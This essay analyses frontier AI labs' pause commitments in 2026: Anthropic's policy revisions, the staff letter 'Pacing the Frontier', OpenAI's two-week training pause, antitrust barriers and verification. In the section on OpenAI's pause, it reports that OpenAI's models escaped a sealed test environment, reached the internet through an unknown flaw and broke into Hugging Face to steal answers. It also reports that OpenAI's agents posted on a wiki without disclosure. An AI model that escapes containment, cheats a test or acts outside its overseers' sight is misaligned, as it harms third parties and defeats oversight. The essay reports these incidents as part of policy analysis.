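Marginal risk can be a misleading measure of a company's share in the danger, because it can fall even as every company becomes more dangerous. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41 per cent. If one company stops, it falls to about 34 per cent, so each company's marginal risk is about 7 points. Now suppose each company is five times as dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance. The total is about 97 per cent,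 and it falls only to about 94 per cent if one company stops, so each company's marginal risk is about 3 points, roughly half what it was before.

Anthropic put some limits on this argument. It promised to admit when its models were dangerous in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk was small. If marginal risk played a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of its directors, would have to approve the risk report. The company would also have to describe what it had done to encourage regulation.

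Anthropic published four more versions by July, none of which restored the old commitment. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This wording is more favorable to pausing than version 3.0's, but it is not a promise. Version 3.4 also redefines the threshold for automated research, on which the promises to delay depend. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly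 because of automation. The second test would not be met if automation only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recounts. In the policy itself, Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could do harm, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That argument needs four premises:

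1. If Anthropic paused, its rivals would not slow down.
2. Their safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's.
3. During the pause, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.
4. If Anthropic carries on, its work does not speed its rivals up.

Karnofsky supports the first premise with his own judgement, writing in his post that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He declines to name them. He may be right, but nobody has tried pausing alone. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

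Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to what Anthropic does. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 imitators in all. Writing a policy is much easier than slowing down, so this doesn't show that rivals would have joined a pause, but it is hard to assume they would have ignored one.

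Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Each of them runs a company that the other must keep up with.

Karnofsky and Anthropic also describe the problem differently. Anthropic justifies the new policy by citing "a collective action problem", while Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. If some rivals would rather race even when everyone else is willing to stop, an agreement can't work unless somebody forces them to join it. If all the rivals would stop together, Anthropic's main task is to make that possible.

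The second premise depends on which rival would take over. The fastest developer sets the pace, and it isn't necessarily the least careful one. If Anthropic had stopped, the new leader would probably have been OpenAI or Google, so what matters is how much safer Anthropic is than those two. Anthropic doesn't compare itself with them in the policy, and its own record is mixed. Its first risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Google is safer, but Anthropic can't establish the premise by reputation alone.

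The third premise is much more plausible for a long pause than for a short one. In 2023 Anthropic expected to survive a pause. It planned to spend the time on security and other safeguards while its customers kept using its existing models. Its researchers could also have kept studying those models, which would have remained among the best in the world while the company's lead lasted. After a few years the models would be obsolete, and so would much of the research that depends on having frontier models.

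The effect of a pause on Anthropic's influence is harder to predict. Karnofsky fears that people would see it as "crying wolf", because the evidence of danger is so unclear. More than nine months after switching on its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic still couldn't show that the risk was high, even with a well-funded randomised trial. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have pushed others to act, though they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky allows that pausing alone to warn of the danger might one day be the best option.

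Anthropic doesn't address the fourth premise in its case for the new policy. When it makes a marginal risk argument, it must discuss any benefits of advancing the frontier, but it doesn't have to estimate how much its advances speed up other developers. Yet Anthropic says Chinese companies trained models on millions of exchanges with Claude. American rivals can also see what it has achieved and try to match it. Nobody has measured the total effect, and it may be small. But Anthropic has offered the least evidence on this premise, the one that its own conduct helps make true or false.

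The argument is fairly strong against stopping alone for years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, but much weaker against a developer pausing for a few months when its lead is about that long. Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended commitment with a shorter one, but it chose not to make any unconditional promise to pause.

### AI that builds its successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warned that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. The company supported the warning with figures about its own work. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In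 a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude was also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model from the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

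Anthropic had justified carrying on in February by pointing to its rivals, but most of the evidence of danger it gave in June came from inside Anthropic. If only Anthropic stopped using Claude to build new versions of Claude, it would no longer contribute to this acceleration, though OpenAI and others would presumably continue. If all developers stopped using their models to build new ones, very little of the danger from recursive self-improvement would remain, because no AI can yet build its successor by itself.

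Anthropic wrote that slowing down to gain time would probably be good, unless it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. It wanted the world to be able to pause, and promised to help build systems to check that everyone had stopped. If those systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic had committed to pause in 2023, but was now only predicting its own behaviour, much as Professor Procrastinate predicts whether he will write the review.

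Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and other inputs have many ordinary uses. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, such as the ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the verification systems and the trust took decades. "We don't have that long," Anthropic wrote. That is probably true, but largely because Anthropic and its rivals are moving so fast.

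*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that Anthropic was right to issue the warning but understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

Anthropic conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish "much less" because it would change who was ahead without starting the wider discussion that was missing. This is a milder objection than the one in February, because a lone pause could accomplish less than a joint one and still be worthwhile.

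Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The company's 2023 policy had specified the first two, at least for the next level of danger. Warning signs in its tests would trigger the pause, and adequate safeguards would end it. The policy's main defect was that Anthropic judged itself. In June, Anthropic proposed no trigger for itself.

### A shared problem or a discarded brake

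Anthropic's defenders can consistently argue that the company found it couldn't meet the highest safety standards alone, said so before it had to break a promise, and then began working on an arrangement that would let everyone slow down together. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

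They are less satisfied with what replaced it. They say Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing especially capable models. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

A less generous account is that Anthropic gave up the only means of slowing down that it controlled, then asked for one that nobody could yet build. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because the company had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would probably have felt "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, according to the essay's page on LessWrong.

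This loss of trust makes the June proposal harder to carry out. Rivals will stop only if they expect Anthropic to stop too, and they have seen it withdraw a commitment to pause before the commitment ever led to one. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they do, Anthropic will have helped make its prediction that it can't rely on its rivals look more accurate.

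Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before the essay appeared, and had recently overtaken OpenAI in valuation, at $965 billion. The claim that Claude does most of the company's coding is both a warning and good advertising. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay.

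David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used safety rules to hold back competitors. Anthropic rejects this. A joint pause would suit a company in the lead because it could preserve that lead, so rivals have reason to be wary of such an offer. But a pause would also hold back the growth that Anthropic's investors are paying for. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, training runs are still hard to verify and AI may learn to build its successors.

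Anthropic's next steps gave rivals little reason to slow down. Five days after the essay, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In August it disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's engineers can still use it to help build the next one.

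## The 2026 appeal by AI company staff for a way to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, staff from Anthropic and rival companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole AI frontier. They wrote that the leading AI companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need more time, they wrote, but nobody had the tools to slow the frontier. Less than eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

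The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction helped the organisers collect so many names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of AI development, thought the signatories were downplaying the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, someone would close it immediately, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes.

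The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI both signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. Mowshowitz noticed hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI, so even if the signatories' employers had agreed to slow down, they would have had an American rival to worry about.

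Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so the staff behind it were not defying their employers. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", and Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios took them to mean that no lab could risk slowing down alone, but pressure can make a choice risky without making it impossible. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote instead that no individual actor was "willing to stop unilaterally". If companies are merely unwilling, Cohen's question applies, and someone can ask them to justify their unwillingness. A junior engineer at OpenAI doesn't set the company's schedule and so can describe the pressure almost as an outsider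 would, but Amodei can't, because his company's schedule is part of the pressure on everyone else.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training when the letter came out. Earlier in July, it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research model on hacking problems. The models broke out of their sealed test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Fortune (2026).

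The next two months went like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents and shuts down a system it uses for training |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 28 July | AI company staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that its next model, Astra, may have "critical" hacking skills |
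| 18 August | OpenAI gives details of a two-week training pause |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 September | OpenAI publishes Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* |
| 8 September | OpenAI reveals results from an unreleased model stronger than Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some of it under stricter controls. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI did not quantify the "great cost and delays to frontier research" it described, but it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models.

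On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute moved rather than stopped. That fairly describes the week after 7 August, but not the earlier pause, when reinforcement learning fell sharply.

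OpenAI halted an important part of its training for two weeks, released a new flagship model about a month later, and then announced that a still stronger model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The claim that "no company can stop alone" is therefore false if it means that even a short stop would be ruinous. But the pause was much too short and narrow to show whether OpenAI could stop for a year.

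OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its agents had compromised its research systems, which a company would want to secure even if it had no rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

The pause tells us little about how rivals would respond to a longer one. On 14 August Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This is weak evidence that rivals keep racing when one company stops, because Altman had only mentioned the pause in passing by then, OpenAI gave the details after the two weeks were over, and no rival could check what had stopped. Anthropic may also have been right that its own safeguards were better.

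*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which a limited accident like this, or "warning shot", changes little because the winner still takes nearly everything. Some people had hoped such an accident would bring developers together, but a lab that trusts itself more than its rival may even speed up, since stopping the rival from winning now matters more. According to the paper, a warning shot is likely to matter only if it leads to new rules that change what racing is worth, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause.

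### Three days after the release

Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which seems to conflict with the idea that no company can stop alone.

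The strongest reason Pachocki could see for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against "the dangers posed by other AI". In July, Hugging Face had to defend itself against OpenAI's AI. The world would still need defences against other developers' models if OpenAI alone stopped, but if all the developers stopped, people would need defences only against existing models, and the need for much smarter ones would largely disappear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular, since a defender can need better tools than an attacker has, but each developer's new defensive model is also one that the others want to defend against.

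Pachocki was more candid about recursive self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on it because the company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but added that he wasn't saying researchers as a whole should speed up. That position is coherent for someone in a prisoner's dilemma, but this kind of reasoning also keeps the race going.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on the same day. By mid-August its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. The company thought it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it did not "yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

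### A resignation and a charge of hypocrisy

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that the industry's warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who expressed fear in private toned it down for the press. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

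Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore no longer gained from raising Anthropic's valuation. This removes one reason to doubt that he meant his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The computer scientist Cal Newport found this reply more shocking than the resignation. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the reply as a threat because Hubinger works for a company that is building the technology he warns about.

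Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but not about whether to take part. Hubinger could use the argument Glover considered for his chemical weapons scientist, that leaving would change nothing and staying might help. This argument is better for a safety researcher than for the company, because Anthropic could keep building new models without Hubinger, perhaps less safely.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Two days before Bores wrote this, Pachocki had named third-party auditors as one way to enforce safety standards.

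OpenAI replied, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged that "right now we don't have one". This was a real gap, because OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had posted on a German wiki for two months without the company disclosing it. But reporting incidents would not address the complaint about audits.

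The rest of OpenAI's record is mixed. It opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 it said the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A company can also consistently want one national audit rule and oppose fifty different state rules. To make that defence convincing, OpenAI would have to say which audit law it would accept and lobby for it as hard as it lobbies against the others.

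### Why the companies can't simply agree to stop

Direct appeals to the companies had failed before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) recalls this episode in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and explains why a joint pause could be illegal in the United States.

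Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the parties hoped to achieve, including agreements between competitors to limit output. If AI companies agreed to stop developing and selling new models, a court might well put the agreement in that category.

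How great the legal danger is depends on the design. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause by its developer and by others working on similar models:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
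- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. This is the riskiest version.

Commitments, inspections and penalties would help a pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. The companies could argue that the pause was for safety, but that defense might fail. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

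Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for the companies to go to the government, as the signatories did. If Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of danger, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Federal agencies, which had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could also issue guidance on safety agreements. Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for doing nothing, because it doesn't stop any company from pausing alone or lobbying for such a statute.

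The companies also have no reliable way to check on one another. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the research needs relatively few chips. By OpenAI's own August figures, an inspector who measured only total computing power would have seen a fall of about 2 per cent and might have missed the restrictions on Astra. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to know which models the chips were training.

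Questioning people may be an easier way to detect cheating than inspecting chips. The paper lists secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and even sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are among those most likely to know if their employer cheated, so a company that wanted rivals to trust it could promise to let its staff talk to inspectors.

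### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A lab that warns about its own technology is asking its rivals to slow down, and it would benefit if they did. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, examines how that incentive affects honest warnings. The model has two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

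An example with invented numbers shows how suspicion weakens a warning. Lab B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous. Lab A has a test that raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time if they will be, and 10 per cent of the time if they won't. If B trusts A to report the result honestly, an alarm should raise B's estimate to 69 per cent. But if B suspects that A would find something alarming to announce half the time even if there were no danger, the same announcement should raise B's estimate only to 31 per cent.

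The paper finds that a lab can damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning seem more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. OpenAI was in that position after Anthropic's June essay, since it could compare Anthropic's figures on automated research with its own. The figures OpenAI published in September showed the same trend. OpenAI's admission that computing power had largely moved from Astra to other models is also easy to believe, because it makes its restraint look less impressive.

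But credible evidence may not be enough. The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs demand too much evidence before acting because they fear falling behind. (Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed.) Suppose a lab gives up 2 units of value to do a safety project that would prevent a loss of 10 if the danger is real. The project is worth doing if the danger is more than 20 per cent likely. If the lab loses a further 6 by doing the project alone and falling behind, the danger has to be more than 80 per cent likely.

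Suppose both labs believe the danger is 60 per cent likely. Neither will start the project alone if they have been racing, but both might continue it if they were already doing it and neither would gain too much by overtaking the other. So the labs could agree about the danger and still do nothing because they started out racing.

OpenAI and Anthropic looked rather like the two labs in the model in September 2026, but we can't tell from the model whether it explains what they did. It shows that two labs can ignore a genuine warning without either being foolish or dishonest. Real companies also have investors to please and may disagree about the risk. We also can't use the model to determine whether a particular warning was tactical. For that, people would need to see the evidence a company chose not to publish.

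### What would make the appeal credible

A credible appeal would involve something that a company planning to race regardless would be reluctant to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies how a country with powerful AI could convince others that it won't abuse its position, models several such signals. A country can accept a loss up front, keep accepting losses over time, or commit itself in a way that will make it suffer later if it breaks its word.

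Coxon gave up his equity up front, though he could speak only for himself. OpenAI lost two weeks of important training to its pause and is still spending money on monitoring, but a company might have accepted both just to keep its models from attacking its own systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly halted cryptography research later in the year. That was a greater sacrifice, since they weren't repairing their own security, but the halt was narrow.

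A published trigger constrains a company if it specifies in advance what would make the company stop and the company then stops. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "critical" threshold so that it could work out better safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold, many Astra workloads stopped until they could move to more secure systems. The company released the model 27 days later. It may have done enough in that time, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had, and it was rewriting the framework while applying it. Anthropic had dropped its own unconditional trigger in February.

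Supporting binding rules is a good test because a company can't easily back out of a law once its competitors start to catch up. By December 2026 OpenAI had called for mandatory reporting on automated research, and its chief scientist had called for mandatory safety standards. Bores's complaint about audits still counted against OpenAI. Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to stop at any level of danger.

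A verifiable conditional pause would most directly test whether companies would stop if their rivals did. Anthropic has said what it would expect to do, but by December no developer had agreed with a rival on terms for a joint pause or on how to verify one. Even good verification might not be enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good but don't know whether the other is rational enough to stop too. If trust is low, they race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

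In this model, faster monitoring can at first make things worse. If a firm will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing on until then, so both may prefer to stop second. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when monitoring is fast enough. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, concludes in *Import AI 468* that developers need ways to share information about their progress and to check what they tell one another. Anthropic has offered to pause if others verifiably do so, which means it is not offering to stop first.

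One developer may have to pause before the others do, but only briefly. OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop an important part of its training for two weeks and remain among the leaders. A developer could announce a two-week pause in advance, let outsiders inspect it while it was happening, and offer to extend it for as long as its rivals paused too. It would lose little if they refused, and everyone would learn something about whether they were willing to stop.
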